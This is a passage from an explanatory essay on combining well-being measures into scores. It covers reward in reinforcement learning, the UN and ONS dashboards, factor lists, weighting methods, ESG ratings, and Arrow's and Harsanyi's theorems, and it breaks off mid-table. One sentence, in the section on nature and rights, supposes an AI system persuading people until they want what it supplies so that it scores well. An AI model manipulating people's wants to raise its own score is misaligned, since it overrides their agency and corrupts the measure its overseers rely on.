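Machine-learning researchers have had a similar dispute about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is normally a scalar, meaning a single number. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed in *Reward is enough* (2021) that maximising reward in a rich environment could be enough to produce abilities such as perception, language and social intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that systems with several objectives, including safety, need a separate reward for each, because adding the rewards up in advance fixes the trade-offs and discards information.

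Later work made the disagreement more precise. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Michael Bowling and colleagues, 2023) sets out conditions under which a scalar reward can express a goal. These include completeness, continuity, and requirements about risk and time. Silver and Sutton still favoured a scalar in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), but suggested that a neural network could compute it from many signals and adjust it to what users want. People could then change the trade-offs later, though the system would still learn from one number at a time.

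### The United Nations dashboard

The most prominent recent attempt to keep the measures separate is the United Nations expert group's report of May 2026. It has 31 indicators in four groups: five on peace, human rights and respect for the planet; fourteen on current well-being; six on equity and inclusion; and six on the resources a society passes on, from buildings to trust.

The group includes separate indicators for greenhouse gas emissions and biodiversity because a total for wealth can hide damage to nature. If a country cuts down its forests and builds roads, the total may rise. The group warns that such gains in other kinds of capital can create a "sustainability mirage". This is a good reason not to let gains in one measure compensate for losses in another when the damage can't be reversed.

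Keeping the measures separate doesn't solve every problem. The group lists torture, forced disappearances, extrajudicial killings and crimes against humanity among the violations that metrics can't capture. It wants qualitative monitoring and strong institutions to complement its five indicators for peace, rights and the planet. If that is right, a government's treatment of its prisoners belongs in a written judgement alongside the dashboard.

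The group also acknowledges that when one indicator improves and another gets worse, a dashboard can't show whether the country is better off overall or how much progress it has made. This is the problem of the three agents on a larger scale. The group considers GDP's narrowness a strength as well as a limitation, since it gives people one figure to compare across countries and years. It sketched two headline measures, income adjusted for inequality and the broader synthetic index by Decerf and his co-authors, but didn't agree on either.

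### Britain's seven headline measures

Britain has used a dashboard for longer. Its Office for National Statistics (ONS) has tracked national well-being since 2011 and now publishes 59 measures a year. The ONS's *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (February 2026) introduced a shorter quarterly set of seven: life satisfaction, trust in others, self-reported health, GDP per head, trust in government, greenhouse gas emissions per head, and young people not in education, employment or training. The ONS calls them proxies that don't fully capture their domains. It had already paused its quarterly emissions estimates, and the September edition reports the share of energy from low-carbon sources.

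In September, the ONS found that GDP per head and low-carbon energy had risen over both the short and the long term. Fewer people reported low life satisfaction than five years earlier. About one in four people still trusted the government, and trust in others was broadly stable. Self-reported health had worsened, and the share of young people in neither education nor work had risen. The ONS concluded that progress had "not been consistent" and gave no overall verdict.

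Readers will probably combine the measures into a single score themselves. Someone who counts three improvements, two declines and two measures with little change has given each measure the same weight, whether or not they meant to. The baseline also matters. Life satisfaction looks better than it did five years ago partly because the comparison starts during the pandemic, and the February edition had found average satisfaction still below its pre-pandemic peak. A dashboard makes such details easier to see than an index does, but its maker still has to choose which years to compare.

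### The negotiations since May

Critics of the United Nations group disagree about what it should have done. The Club of Rome's *Moving beyond GDP is no longer a rhetorical ambition* urged it not to avoid an overall index just because people contest the methods, and recommended technical work towards a robust one. Bizikova, of the International Institute for Sustainable Development, doubts that anyone can match GDP's level of aggregation, because many aspects of well-being can't be priced. She warns that a dashboard with too many indicators may reach only a small group of decision makers and highly engaged readers, and favours a limited set of headline measures.

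Governments are divided too. Spain and Guyana began the talks among member states in May, and more than 160 submissions arrived by late August. A paper followed on 4 September. According to the UN's *Beyond GDP intergovernmental process resumes* (2026), it found that some contributors wanted no headline number, some a few and others a single composite index. In November the talks were resuming under Spain and Malaysia, and consultations were planned before negotiations on a General Assembly resolution.

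## Which factors count

A dashboard shows factors without weighting them, but someone still has to choose which factors to include. Leaving a factor out has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. If a town's dashboard omits companionship, a charity that visits housebound people will appear to do almost nothing.

### Four lists

Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, names ten capabilities that she thinks a life with dignity requires. In 2009, a commission led by Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi recommended eight domains for measuring well-being. VanderWeele (2017), in *On the Promotion of Human Flourishing*, proposes five domains of flourishing and adds financial stability as a sixth that helps to sustain the others. Lima de Miranda and Snower (2020), in *Recoupling Economic and Social Prosperity*, use four elements: solidarity, agency,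 material gain and environmental sustainability. They define agency as people's power to shape their lives through their own efforts.

| Factor | Nussbaum | Stiglitz commission | VanderWeele | Lima de Miranda and Snower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Life; bodily health | Health | Mental and physical health | Life expectancy, within agency |
| Happiness | Emotions, in part | Reported separately | Happiness and life satisfaction | None |
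| Learning | Senses, imagination and thought | Education | None | Years of schooling, within agency |
| Purpose | Practical reason | None | Meaning and purpose | Agency, in part |
| Relationships | Affiliation | Social connections | Close social relationships | Solidarity |
| Character | None | None | Character and virtue | Giving and helping, within solidarity |
| Work and leisure | Play; control over one's environment | Personal activities, including work | None | Insecure work, within agency |
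| Political voice | Control over one's environment | Political voice and governance | None | Confidence in government, within agency |
| Safety | Bodily integrity | Physical and economic insecurity | Financial and material stability, in part | Insecure work, within agency |
| Material resources | Control over one's environment | Material living standards | Financial and material stability | Material gain |
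| Nature | Other species | Environment | None | Environmental sustainability |

Much of the difference comes from what each list is for. Nussbaum lists what a just society owes its citizens, which can include clinics and freedom of worship but hardly contentment or good character. VanderWeele wanted short questions that people can answer about themselves, so he left out politics, schooling and the environment. A volunteer who registers voters or cleans up a river would score on his list only if people's answers about their own lives changed. The Stiglitz commission has no domain for purpose or character. Lima de Miranda and Snower leave out happiness and measure health only by life expectancy, so a hospice that eases dying patients' pain would add nothing to their agency index.

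Richardson and colleagues point out that official bodies use very similar lists, all of which include health, housing, work, relationships and the natural environment. This agreement is reassuring, but it may arise partly because statistical offices work from the same kinds of surveys. Richardson and colleagues also think it better to include too many values than to leave out an important one. That is good advice for a public discussion but riskier for a single score, because overlapping factors can count the same good more than once.

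### Who draws up the list

*Human Rights and Capabilities* (Sen, 2005) opposes a single, complete and permanent list written by theorists without public discussion. Sen does not object to lists in general, and he helped choose the three components of the Human Development Index. He argues that the right list depends on its purpose and on circumstances. A rough comparison of countries needs different items from a bill of rights. When India became independent in 1947, it made sense to concentrate on basic health and elementary schooling, but Sen thinks internet access has since become important to all Indians. People also learn from argument what earlier lists missed, as when feminist economists drew attention to freedom from fixed family roles.

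Sen had held this view for years, and Nussbaum had already replied that praising freedom or capability in general is too vague to guide anyone. Freedoms conflict. A law against marital rape takes a freedom away from husbands, and a limit on campaign donations takes one away from the rich. Someone has to judge which freedoms are central, which are trivial and which are bad. In a public discussion in 2001, Sen answered that freedom is like male strength, which is good in itself although men can use it to beat women. Nussbaum seems right to have objected that some freedoms, such as an employer's freedom to discriminate by race, are unjust by definition.

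She also doubts that what people would pay can settle which factors count. A motorcyclist might pay a lot to ride without a helmet, while many citizens would pay little for the right to vote. Yet she considers voting a basic entitlement and riding without a helmet a trivial freedom. She doesn't think each country should decide for itself whether girls deserve an education either, since an argument can be good before most people accept it, as Gandhi's and Martin Luther King's were.

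Nussbaum and Sen disagree less than they seem to. Nussbaum calls her list open-ended, has revised it several times, and leaves the details to each country's citizens, legislature and courts. Sen requires more than majority support. The discussion must be open and informed and must include people from outside the society, so he could reject a decision against schooling for girls if the people who made it had silenced women. So he too starts from a fixed commitment. Jansson (2015), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, argues that Sen treats deliberation as valuable without having reached that view through deliberation. A town could reasonably write its own list and still bar any vote from removing a few items, such as safety from assault.

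Nussbaum's theory sets a threshold for each of ten capabilities, and she thinks a society that neglects one to promote the others has wronged its citizens. In *Creating Capabilities* (2011), she declines to offer a comprehensive assessment of a society's quality of life, even for comparisons. A scorer who averaged the ten capabilities would therefore misuse them. Counting the people who fall below at least one threshold would be closer to her view.

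Choosing capabilities also changes what the scorer has to measure. When Gandhi fasted in protest, he was as badly nourished as a famine victim, but he could have eaten. Sen uses this case to separate what people achieve from what they are free to achieve. Body weight alone wouldn't distinguish Gandhi from the famine victim, so a scorer who cares about opportunity also needs to know what food was available to each.

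### Financial security

Suppose two cleaners each earn £21,600 a year. One gets £1,800 every month, while the other's pay varies between £900 and £2,700 a month with little notice, so she can't safely sign a lease or book a childminder. An employer who moves her onto steady pay makes her better off without changing national income. This is a reason to include financial security in a non-economic score but leave out the level of income.

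Wages reflect part of the difference between secure and insecure work if employers have to pay more for insecure work. But as with dangerous jobs, a worker with no other offer may not get the extra pay.

The indicator then has to measure security and not just income. VanderWeele's questions ask how often people worry about meeting their monthly expenses, and about safety, food or housing. A pay rise would reduce those worries as well, so anyone who added his measure to a money total would count part of the rise twice. Lima de Miranda and Snower use an estimate of the earnings that workers can expect to lose through unemployment. If a worker has a 10 percent chance of losing her job, would be out of work for six months and would receive benefits worth 40 percent of her pay, the expected loss is

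0.10 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.03,

or 3 percent of a year's pay. This measure is closer to security, because a pay rise that left the risk and the benefit rate unchanged wouldn't affect it. It misses the cleaner's problem, though, since she has kept her job.

### Causes and their effects

Richardson and colleagues distinguish basic values, which matter for their own sake, from derivative ones, which matter because of something else. Many official lists mix the two. Lima de Miranda and Snower criticise the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals for listing ends, such as eliminating extreme poverty, alongside means, such as global partnerships. Their own agency index has a similar problem, because it includes life expectancy as a stand-in for conditions people need to make free decisions.

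Scoring both a cause and its effect distorts agents' scores. Suppose a town scores health and vaccination coverage, each on a scale from 0 to 1. One agent runs a vaccination drive that raises coverage by 0.2 and, as a result, health by 0.1. Another agent cleans the water supply, which also raises health by 0.1.

| Factors in the score | Vaccination drive | Clean water |
|---|---|---|
| Health only | 0.10 | 0.10 |
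| Health and vaccination, weighted equally | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The two agents have improved people's health equally, but the one running the vaccination drive now scores three times as much. Dropping vaccination coverage from the list of factors fixes this. Coverage should stay only if it represents benefits that the health figure doesn't yet include, such as diseases that today's children will avoid in twenty years. The scorer would then have to estimate those later benefits and keep them separate from this year's.

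A score that includes both life satisfaction and its causes also counts those causes twice. Suppose the score is half health and half life satisfaction, and each unit of health adds 0.4 units of satisfaction. Health then has an effective weight of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.7, although the scorer meant to give it 0.5.

Two factors can rise and fall together without any double counting. Illness and loneliness often go together, but each is bad on its own. A useful test is whether a factor would still matter if it changed nothing else on the list.

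Good government only partly passes this test. Many people would object to losing the vote even if the new rulers ran the hospitals just as well, so political voice can be its own factor. Efficient road repairs matter mainly because people travel safely and arrive on time, and these benefits may already be counted under safety and leisure. A general rating for "quality of government" combines political voice with these services. It would be better to score political voice separately and count the rest through its effects on other factors.

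### Nature and rights

Even the lists that mention nature mostly treat it in terms of its value to people. Nussbaum lists the capability to live with concern for animals, plants and the natural world. Lima de Miranda and Snower adopt a definition of sustainability that aims to protect raw materials and prevent harm to humans. Richardson and colleagues, however, hold that the environment has intrinsic value beyond its importance for human well-being.

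The philosopher Richard Routley gave the best-known argument for that position in *Is There a Need for a New, an Environmental, Ethic?* (1973). He imagined that the last person on Earth destroys every animal and plant before dying. No human is left to suffer, so a score based on human welfare would not fall, but most people think the destruction is terrible. The scorer can account for this reaction in the case of animals that feel pain or pleasure by also counting their welfare. The argument is weaker for a forest without such animals, because our reaction may come from having lived in a world where forests matter to somebody. A scorer who accepts the argument must still decide how much human health a forest is worth.

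Some people would set limits instead. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) defines value as a contribution to people's lasting capabilities to flourish within social and planetary limits, and doesn't let gains elsewhere make up for crossing a critical threshold. Ruan assumes that current AI systems have no welfare, but would revise who counts as a beneficiary if credible evidence appeared. Ruan also puts particular weight on people's agency, because an AI system can recommend and persuade until people want what it supplies, and would then score well if only satisfied wants counted. Ruan hasn't yet given a formula or set the threshold levels.

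A score based only on outcomes can leave out whether people's rights were respected. Sen describes a woman named Natasha who wants to go out for the evening. If the authorities order her to go out, they violate her freedom even though she does what she would have chosen anyway. Sen also notes that women tend to live longer than men when both get the same care, so someone who cared only about equal lifespans could argue for giving men more medical attention. That would be unfair to sick women even if it closed the gap.

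Adding "rights violations avoided" to the list helps only partly. Suppose the police torture one suspect and thereby stop a gang from torturing five people. A count of violations gives the police a net score of plus four, and a larger weight on rights raises their score further. People who see rights as constraints on action believe the police must not torture the suspect at all. The scorer can respect this view only by judging an agent's actions separately from their results.

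### Survey trust and lost wallets

A scorer may choose the right factor and still measure it badly. For example, surveys usually measure trust by asking whether most people can be trusted. In *How General Is Trust in "Most People"?* (2011), Jan Delhey, Kenneth Newton and Christian Welzel compared answers to this question with people's trust in specific groups, such as neighbours and strangers, in 51 countries. In rich countries "most people" tended to include strangers, but in China and other countries with a Confucian tradition it often meant a much narrower circle. The same level of reported trust can therefore mean different things in different countries.

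Alain Cohn, Michel André Maréchal, David Tannenbaum and Christian Lukas Zünd tested behaviour in *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019). Their assistants handed in more than 17,000 "lost" wallets at the front desks of banks, hotels, museums, police stations and similar places in 355 cities in 40 countries. Each wallet was a transparent case that held a shopping list, a key and business cards with the supposed owner's email address. Some also held about $13 in local currency.

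The researchers counted a wallet as reported if someone emailed the owner within 100 days. People reported about 40 percent of the wallets without money and 51 percent of those with money. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets containing about $94, and the rate rose to 72 percent. Country averages ranged from 14 percent in China to 76 percent in Switzerland.

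In a later paper, *What Do Cross-Country Surveys Tell Us about Social Capital?*, the same researchers found a strong correlation between these rates and survey answers about trust, so the survey question does contain information about how countries differ. China is an exception, with one of the highest shares of people who say most people can be trusted but the lowest rate of emails.

The narrow meaning of "most people" may explain part of this, but the wallet test was also flawed. Qian Yang and colleagues repeated it with 500 wallets in *Unraveling Controversies over Civic Honesty Measurement* (2023), and also checked whether staff had kept the wallets safe. Staff emailed the owners of only about a quarter of the wallets, but the team recovered more than three quarters. Many employees apparently held on to the wallet and waited for its owner to come back, so counting emails badly underestimated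 their honesty.

Trust also differs from honesty. In Toronto, people expected a stranger to return their lost wallet less than a quarter of the time, but when a newspaper dropped 20 wallets, 16 came back. A campaign that publicised this result could raise trust without making anyone more honest. It would do some good, because people who fear their neighbours needlessly may stay at home. But a campaign of invented stories could raise the survey figure just as much. To tell the two campaigns apart, a scorer needs evidence of how people behave as well as what they believe. Even with a correlation across 40 countries, a rise in a town's survey figure doesn't show that a youth club has made the town more honest.

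### How much the list changes the result

The Global Flourishing Study, which VanderWeele and Byron Johnson lead, surveyed more than 200,000 people in 22 countries and published its first main results in 2025. Its index averages twelve answers on a scale from 0 to 10, two for each of VanderWeele's six domains, so life satisfaction makes up a twelfth of the score. Indonesia came first and Japan last, whether or not the researchers included the two financial questions. The *World Happiness Report 2025*, which ranks countries by how people rate their lives as a whole, placed Sweden 4th and Indonesia 83rd.

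The two rankings come from different surveys, but the Global Flourishing Study found a similar contrast within a single survey. Rich countries tended to do well on financial security and on people's overall rating of their lives, and less well on meaning, relationships and character. This doesn't prove that Indonesians live better than Swedes, because the character questions ask people to judge their own virtue, and people in some cultures may be more willing to give themselves high scores. Still, a charity that builds friendships or a sense of purpose could look far more valuable on one measure than on the other.

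Ratings of companies provide a more exact test. Investors use ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ESG ratings of 924 firms. The correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54, compared with 0.99 for credit ratings. To explain the disagreement, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated the weight each agency gave each category. They then divided the disagreement into scope (which categories an agency includes), measurement (how it scores them) and weight.

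An invented firm shows how the division works. Each cell gives the firm's score in a category times the rater's weight.

| Category | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour practices | 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.4 × 0.5 |
| Lobbying | 0.5 × 0.4 | Not included |
| Pollution | Not included | 0.2 × 0.5 |
| Rating | 0.68 | 0.30 |

The two ratings differ by 0.38. Lobbying adds 0.20 to one rating and pollution adds 0.10 to the other, so the difference in scope accounts for a net 0.10 of the gap. Both raters cover labour practices, but Rater 1 might look at staff turnover and Rater 2 at court cases. With a shared weight of 0.55, this difference in measurement accounts for (0.8 − 0.4) × 0.55, or 0.22. The remaining 0.06 comes from the raters' different weights.

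For the real ratings, Berg and colleagues attributed 56 percent of the disagreement to measurement, 38 percent to scope and only 6 percent to weight. They also found a halo effect, in which an agency that scored a firm well in one category tended to score it well in others. This effect explained 15 percent of the variation in category scores, even after they allowed for the firm and the category.

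The shares depend partly on how finely someone sorts the indicators. No two agencies used identical indicators, so scope would explain all of the disagreement if only identical indicators counted as measuring the same thing. But the results were similar when Berg and colleagues used categories from an accounting standards board, and again when they repeated the analysis on 2017 data with five of the six agencies. No independent team appears to have replicated the split.

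Weights can still matter despite their small share. They decided the order of the three agents in the first section, though they probably matter less when a rating spreads them over dozens of categories. But these agencies could have agreed on every weight and still disagreed about most firms. Requiring them all to use one standard rating would end the disagreement without improving the measurements. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose this because it would lock in an imperfect measure and discourage research into improving it.

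## Where the weights come from

When a score has only three factors, the weights can determine the whole ranking. Here are the three agents again, with different weights on health, trust and companionship.

| Weights (health, trust, companionship) | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.49 | B |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | C |
| 0.45, 0.10, 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.57 | A |

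A always scores 0.60 because its three factor scores are equal. B beats A by 0.3 on health and on trust, and loses to it by 0.5 on companionship. If companionship has weight w, health and trust share the remaining 1 − w, so B's lead is

0.3 × (1 − w) − 0.5 × w = 0.3 − 0.8w,

which is positive exactly when w is below 0.375.

A town choosing between A and B therefore may not need to agree on the weights. If some residents want to give companionship a weight of 0.1 and others 0.3, they all still prefer B. If their proposals run from 0.3 to 0.5, the ranking depends on which weight they choose, and the scorer should tell them so.

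With C included, a scorer can calculate how often each agent wins across all possible weights. B comes first for about 55 percent of them, C for 40 percent and A for 5 percent. These shares are a good reason not to rank the agents confidently, but they don't show that B is probably best, because the calculation treats a weight of 0.98 on trust as just as reasonable as equal weights.

Real rankings can be just as sensitive to the choice of weights. Decancq and Lugo (2010), in *Weights in multidimensional indices of well-being*, cite a 1987 analysis of 329 American metropolitan areas by climate, health, security and economic performance. Depending on the weights, 134 of the areas could rank first and 150 could rank last, with 59 in both groups.

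### Letting the data set the weights

Some scorers try to avoid the argument by deriving weights from statistics. The most common technique, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the indicators that varies most between agents. Suppose health and trust rise and fall together, companionship is unrelated to both, and the scorer has scaled all three to the same spread. The technique then gives health and trust equal weights and companionship none. Yet, as Decancq and Lugo point out, an indicator that the others don't predict is one of the best reasons to measure more than one.

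Frequency weights make a deprivation count for more when it is rare, on the theory that people feel worse about lacking what almost everyone else has. In one version, the weight is the share of people who are not deprived. If 20 percent of a town is lonely, loneliness gets a weight of 0.8. If it spreads to 60 percent, the weight falls to 0.4, so each lonely person counts half as much as before. This seems wrong for loneliness, though it may be reasonable for goods such as refrigerators.

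A third method gives each agent the weights that maximize its score. All of B's weight would go on health or trust and all of C's on companionship, so both would score 0.9, while A would stay at 0.6. Nobody could complain that the weights were unfair. But an agent may do well on a factor because that factor is easy, and the method would reward this as much as success on something people badly need.

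A deeper problem with these methods is that data on who is ill and who is lonely don't show whether illness or loneliness matters more. David Hume argued more generally that statements about what is the case don't imply what ought to be. The United Nations group accepts that statistical weights are useful for exploring data, but warns that they leave the value judgements implicit. The weights also change when the data change, so an agent's score could fall from one year to the next even if its work stayed the same.

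### Equal weights and experts

Equal weights are the most common choice. Decancq and Lugo quote two researchers who call them "obviously convenient but also universally considered to be wrong". People who defend equal weights usually say that nobody has a reliable basis for anything else. But the result depends on how the scorer divides up the list. If the scorer replaces health with physical health and mental health, and each agent gets its old health score on both, health rises from a third of the total weight to half. C, which had tied with A, drops to 0.50.

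Scorers can also consult experts. In a budget allocation, each expert distributes 100 points among the factors. Bryony Hoskins and Massimiliano Mascherini did this with 27 experts for an index of active citizenship in Europe and used the median answers. In the analytic hierarchy process, experts compare two factors at a time. If an expert thinks health matters twice as much as trust and trust twice as much as companionship, the weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Those answers imply that health matters four times as much as companionship, so if she says it matters only three times as much, the method computes a compromise.

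Shyamal Chowdhury and Lyn Squire asked development researchers around the world to rate the components of the Human Development Index from 0 to 10. The average weights were statistically indistinguishable from equal ones. This gives the index's equal weighting some support, though strong disagreements between individual researchers may have cancelled out in the average.

Experts may also misunderstand what a weight does. In a weighted average, the weights set the exchange rate between normalised units, so they have to change when the endpoints of a scale change. If the scorer widens the health scale from 50–80 years to 40–80, an expert should give health a third more weight relative to the other factors. Someone who gives health 40 points because "health is very important" probably hasn't made this adjustment. It would be better to ask experts how many extra years of healthy life would make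 up for a given rise in loneliness, and calculate the weights from their answers.

Even well-informed experts may not want the same things as the people whose lives they are scoring. Public consultations reduce that problem, but the United Nations group notes that the results depend on how the organisers frame the questions and who they hear from.

### Asking people to choose

Economists can infer people's own weights from prices or life-satisfaction equations, or ask people to choose between imagined situations. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, who had found that people don't always choose the life they expect to be happier, ran the most ambitious survey of this kind. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014), they listed 136 aspects of life drawn from the work of psychologists, philosophers and other economists, then had roughly 4,600 Americans choose between pairs of bundles that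 combined different aspects.

Suppose, as a simplified case, that one option improves your health by 5 points and the other improves your friendships by 8. If people split evenly between them, 5 points of health are worth about as much as 8 points of friendship, so a point of health should get 1.6 times the weight of a point of friendship. With enough choices between different bundles, a statistical model can estimate such ratios for the whole list.

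Happiness and life satisfaction received high weights, but so did aspects related to family, health, security, values and freedoms. This suggests that a life-satisfaction rating leaves out things people care about. In a World Economic Forum article (2015), the researchers also doubted that any small number of survey questions could measure well-being adequately.

The long list makes it less likely that something important is missing, but more likely that something is counted twice. Good health makes people happier, for example, so a respondent who chooses the healthier option may already be counting the happiness. The weights also reflect the value of small improvements to people's current situations, so someone with plenty of friends may give friendship a low weight and still be devastated to lose them all. Finally, the choices were hypothetical, so the method has some of the same problems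 as asking people what they would pay.

How researchers obtain the weights can greatly affect the result. The think tank ODI cites a study of treatment for rheumatoid arthritis in which researchers used several questionnaires, each with its own weights for aspects of health. The highest estimate of the extra cost per quality-adjusted life year was more than double the lowest.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an online *Better Life Index* that recalculates each country's score when visitors change the weights on a list of well-being dimensions. *What matters the most to people?* (Balestra, Boarini and Tosetto, 2018) analysed the weights chosen by almost 130,000 users across 11 dimensions. Health, education and life satisfaction mattered most overall. Users in South America particularly valued education, jobs and civic engagement, while those in Asia-Pacific cared more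 about personal safety and work-life balance.

These users chose to visit a website about well-being statistics, so they may not represent their countries. The current version also starts every weight at 5, the midpoint, so someone who never touches the settings looks the same as someone who believes in equal weights.

Some users also filled in a longer questionnaire. Among them, for most dimensions, including health, jobs, housing and community, people who were more satisfied with that part of their own life gave it more weight. They may have worked for what they already valued. They may also have come to value what they had, and people without friends may have persuaded themselves that friends don't matter much. If so, weights based on preferences share a weakness that Sen found in people's ratings of their own health, because the people who most lack something may be the least likely to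 ask for it.

### Stated weight and actual influence

A factor's weight doesn't tell you how much it influences the ranking. If every agent has the same trust score, trust can't affect their order, even with a weight of 0.9. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, measure a factor's influence as

Sᵢ = V(E(y | xᵢ)) / V(y),

where y is the index, xᵢ is the factor, E is an average and V is the variance, a measure of spread. Sᵢ is the share of the variation in the index that would disappear, on average, if the factor were the same for everyone. When the relationship is a straight line, it equals the squared correlation between the factor and the index.

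In one example, a dean scores her staff on publications, teaching and administration. She gives each a weight of one third and puts them on scales with the same spread. Publications are unrelated to the other two, but people who teach well also tend to do well on administration, with a correlation of 0.7. The influence of publications is then 0.23, compared with 0.66 for each of the others. A researcher could fairly complain that teaching has almost three times as much influence on the ranking as publications, although the formula gives the two equal weight.

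In the 2009 version of the Human Development Index, UNDP gave income a weight of 33 percent and school enrolment 11 percent, but their influence on the index was almost the same, at 0.84 and 0.81. Countries that did well on one indicator usually did well on the others, so changing the weights would have made little difference. The Sustainable Society Index, which covered 151 countries, gave equal weights to the pillars "sustainable use of resources" and "sustainable world". The first accounted for roughly two thirds of the variation in the index and the second for at most about a tenth, because some pillars tended to rise as others fell.

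Paruolo and colleagues also calculated which weights would make each factor's influence match its stated importance. For four of the five indices they tested, some of the weights would have to be negative. If an agent's score gave health a negative weight, the agent would lower its score by improving people's health.

Scorers shouldn't choose weights just to equalise each factor's influence on the ranking. A weight is an exchange rate between factors, and it still applies when a factor has no influence. If every town is equally healthy, health doesn't affect their ranking, but an agent who starts an epidemic should still lose the full value of the health it destroys. Influence is more useful for explaining a ranking to readers. A scorer who tells the public that three factors are equally important should also say which one mainly determines who comes first.

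### Majorities that go in circles

So far, the town has needed only one set of weights. Suppose three residents each have their own.

| Resident | Weights (health, trust, companionship) | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jo | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.49 | B, A, C |
| Kim | 0.45, 0.10, 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.57 | A, C, B |
| Lee | 0.20, 0.45, 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.67 | C, B, A |

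Jo and Lee prefer B to A. Jo and Kim prefer A to C. Kim and Lee prefer C to B. Each resident has a sensible ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that the trouble isn't limited to majority voting. Suppose a finite number of people, at least two, rank at least three options, and we want a rule that turns their rankings into one ranking for society. It seems reasonable to ask four things of this rule.

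1. The rule gives a complete and transitive ranking, whatever rankings people hold.
2. If everyone prefers one option to another, society does too.
3. Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
4. No single person's preferences always decide the matter.

No rule satisfies all four conditions. Arrow's theorem covers only rules that start from rankings, so it doesn't show, as is sometimes claimed, that the idea of a society's welfare makes no sense. Sen stressed how much rankings leave out. We can't tell from Jo's ranking whether she slightly prefers B or her life depends on it, and we can't tell from any ranking whether Jo would gain more from B than Kim would lose. Sen also showed that the impossibility remains even if we know how strongly each person feels on a private scale of their own. We also need to be able to compare one person with another.

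The residents could, for example, average their weights. The averages are about 0.38, 0.28 and 0.33, which put B first with 0.63, ahead of A with 0.60 and C with 0.58. Averaging avoids the circle because it uses the sizes of the weights and compares them between persons, treating a tenth of Jo's weight as equal to a tenth of Kim's. This gives each resident an equal say, which is a fair way to settle a public decision, but it doesn't account for the possibility that Kim badly needs company while Jo will be fine whoever wins.

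### What has to be comparable

Different ways of combining people's well-being require different comparisons of it. *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda and colleagues, 2025) collects older theorems on this for engineers who design systems such as traffic control and water distribution. Its formulas use costs, but the results also apply to well-being.

| What we can compare | Rule |
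|---|---|
| Who is worse off, but not by how much | The minimum |
| Each person's gains with their own other gains, but nothing across people | Only a dictatorship, unless we weaken the third condition; then the product of everyone's gains from a fixed starting point |
| Gains and losses across people, but not how well off they are | A weighted sum |
| Both gains and levels across people | The average, plus a term for how unequally people fare |

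The minimum also requires a mild fairness condition. If the rule must treat everyone alike, the weights in the sum and the product must be equal.

This explains which survey errors matter. A person who always rates her life too low doesn't distort a sum of gains, but if the score uses the minimum, she may look like the worst-off person when she isn't.

Shilov and colleagues recommend deciding what can be compared before choosing an aggregation rule. Engineers often do the reverse and add up burdens because the sum is easy to compute. A traffic system can measure everyone's delay in minutes, but a ten-minute delay may harm a surgeon's patient far more than a shopper. The designer can collect more information or decide on political grounds to count everybody's minutes equally. Either may be defensible, but counting minutes equally is a choice about fairness rather than a measurement.

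### Harsanyi's argument for adding

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave a surprising argument for the weighted sum. He started from choices under risk. Suppose each person's preferences between gambles follow the standard theory of rational choice, so that we can give every outcome a utility and the person prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. Suppose society's preferences between gambles follow the same theory. Finally, suppose that whenever everyone is indifferent between two gambles, society is indifferent too. Harsanyi proved that social welfare must then be

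W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ,

apart from a constant, where uᵢ is person i's utility and aᵢ is a weight. If society must also prefer whatever is better for someone and worse for nobody, the weights are positive.

Sen, and later the economist John Weymark, objected that the theorem doesn't prove utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the total of people's well-being. It looks like a proof because none of its assumptions involves adding. But its utilities describe how people choose between gambles and may not measure how well off people are.

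Suppose we could measure well-being from 0 to 100, and a cautious person were indifferent between a guaranteed 25 and an even chance of 0 or 100. Her utility could then be the square root of her well-being, because the guaranteed 25 has a utility of 5, and the gamble's possible utilities of 0 and 10 also average 5. For two such people with equal weights, Harsanyi's formula ranks 25 for each as equal to 0 for one and 100 for the other. Total well-being is 50 in the first case and 100 in the second, so maximising the formula's sum of utilities need not maximise total well-being.

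John Broome replies in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that we may have no clearer idea of amounts of well-being than the one we get from weighing risks. If so, there is no separate 0 to 100 scale for the utilities to distort. This is a serious answer for philosophers, but it is less help to a scorer who already has a separate scale, such as life satisfaction, and can't assume that adding its ratings gives Harsanyi's sum. The theorem also doesn't settle how much weight each person should get, so comparisons between people still have to come from somewhere else.

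Peter Diamond challenged a different assumption in 1967. Suppose a clinic has one dose of medicine and two equally sick patients, one of whom is the manager's cousin. The clinic could toss a coin or give the dose to the cousin. Under Harsanyi's assumptions, a society that is indifferent about which patient gets the dose must also be indifferent between these two options. Most people think the coin toss is better because it gives both patients a chance. A sum of the patients' utilities wouldn't include that fairness, but it could be added to a score as a separate factor.

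### How much priority for the worse off

Even if we can compare people's well-being fully, we still have to decide whether a gain matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. On what Derek Parfit called the priority view, it does. Suppose three agents, X, Y and Z, would leave a town's two residents, Mo and Nell, at different levels of well-being on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Agent | Mo | Nell | Sum | Sum of square roots | Minimum |
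|---|---|---|---|---|---|
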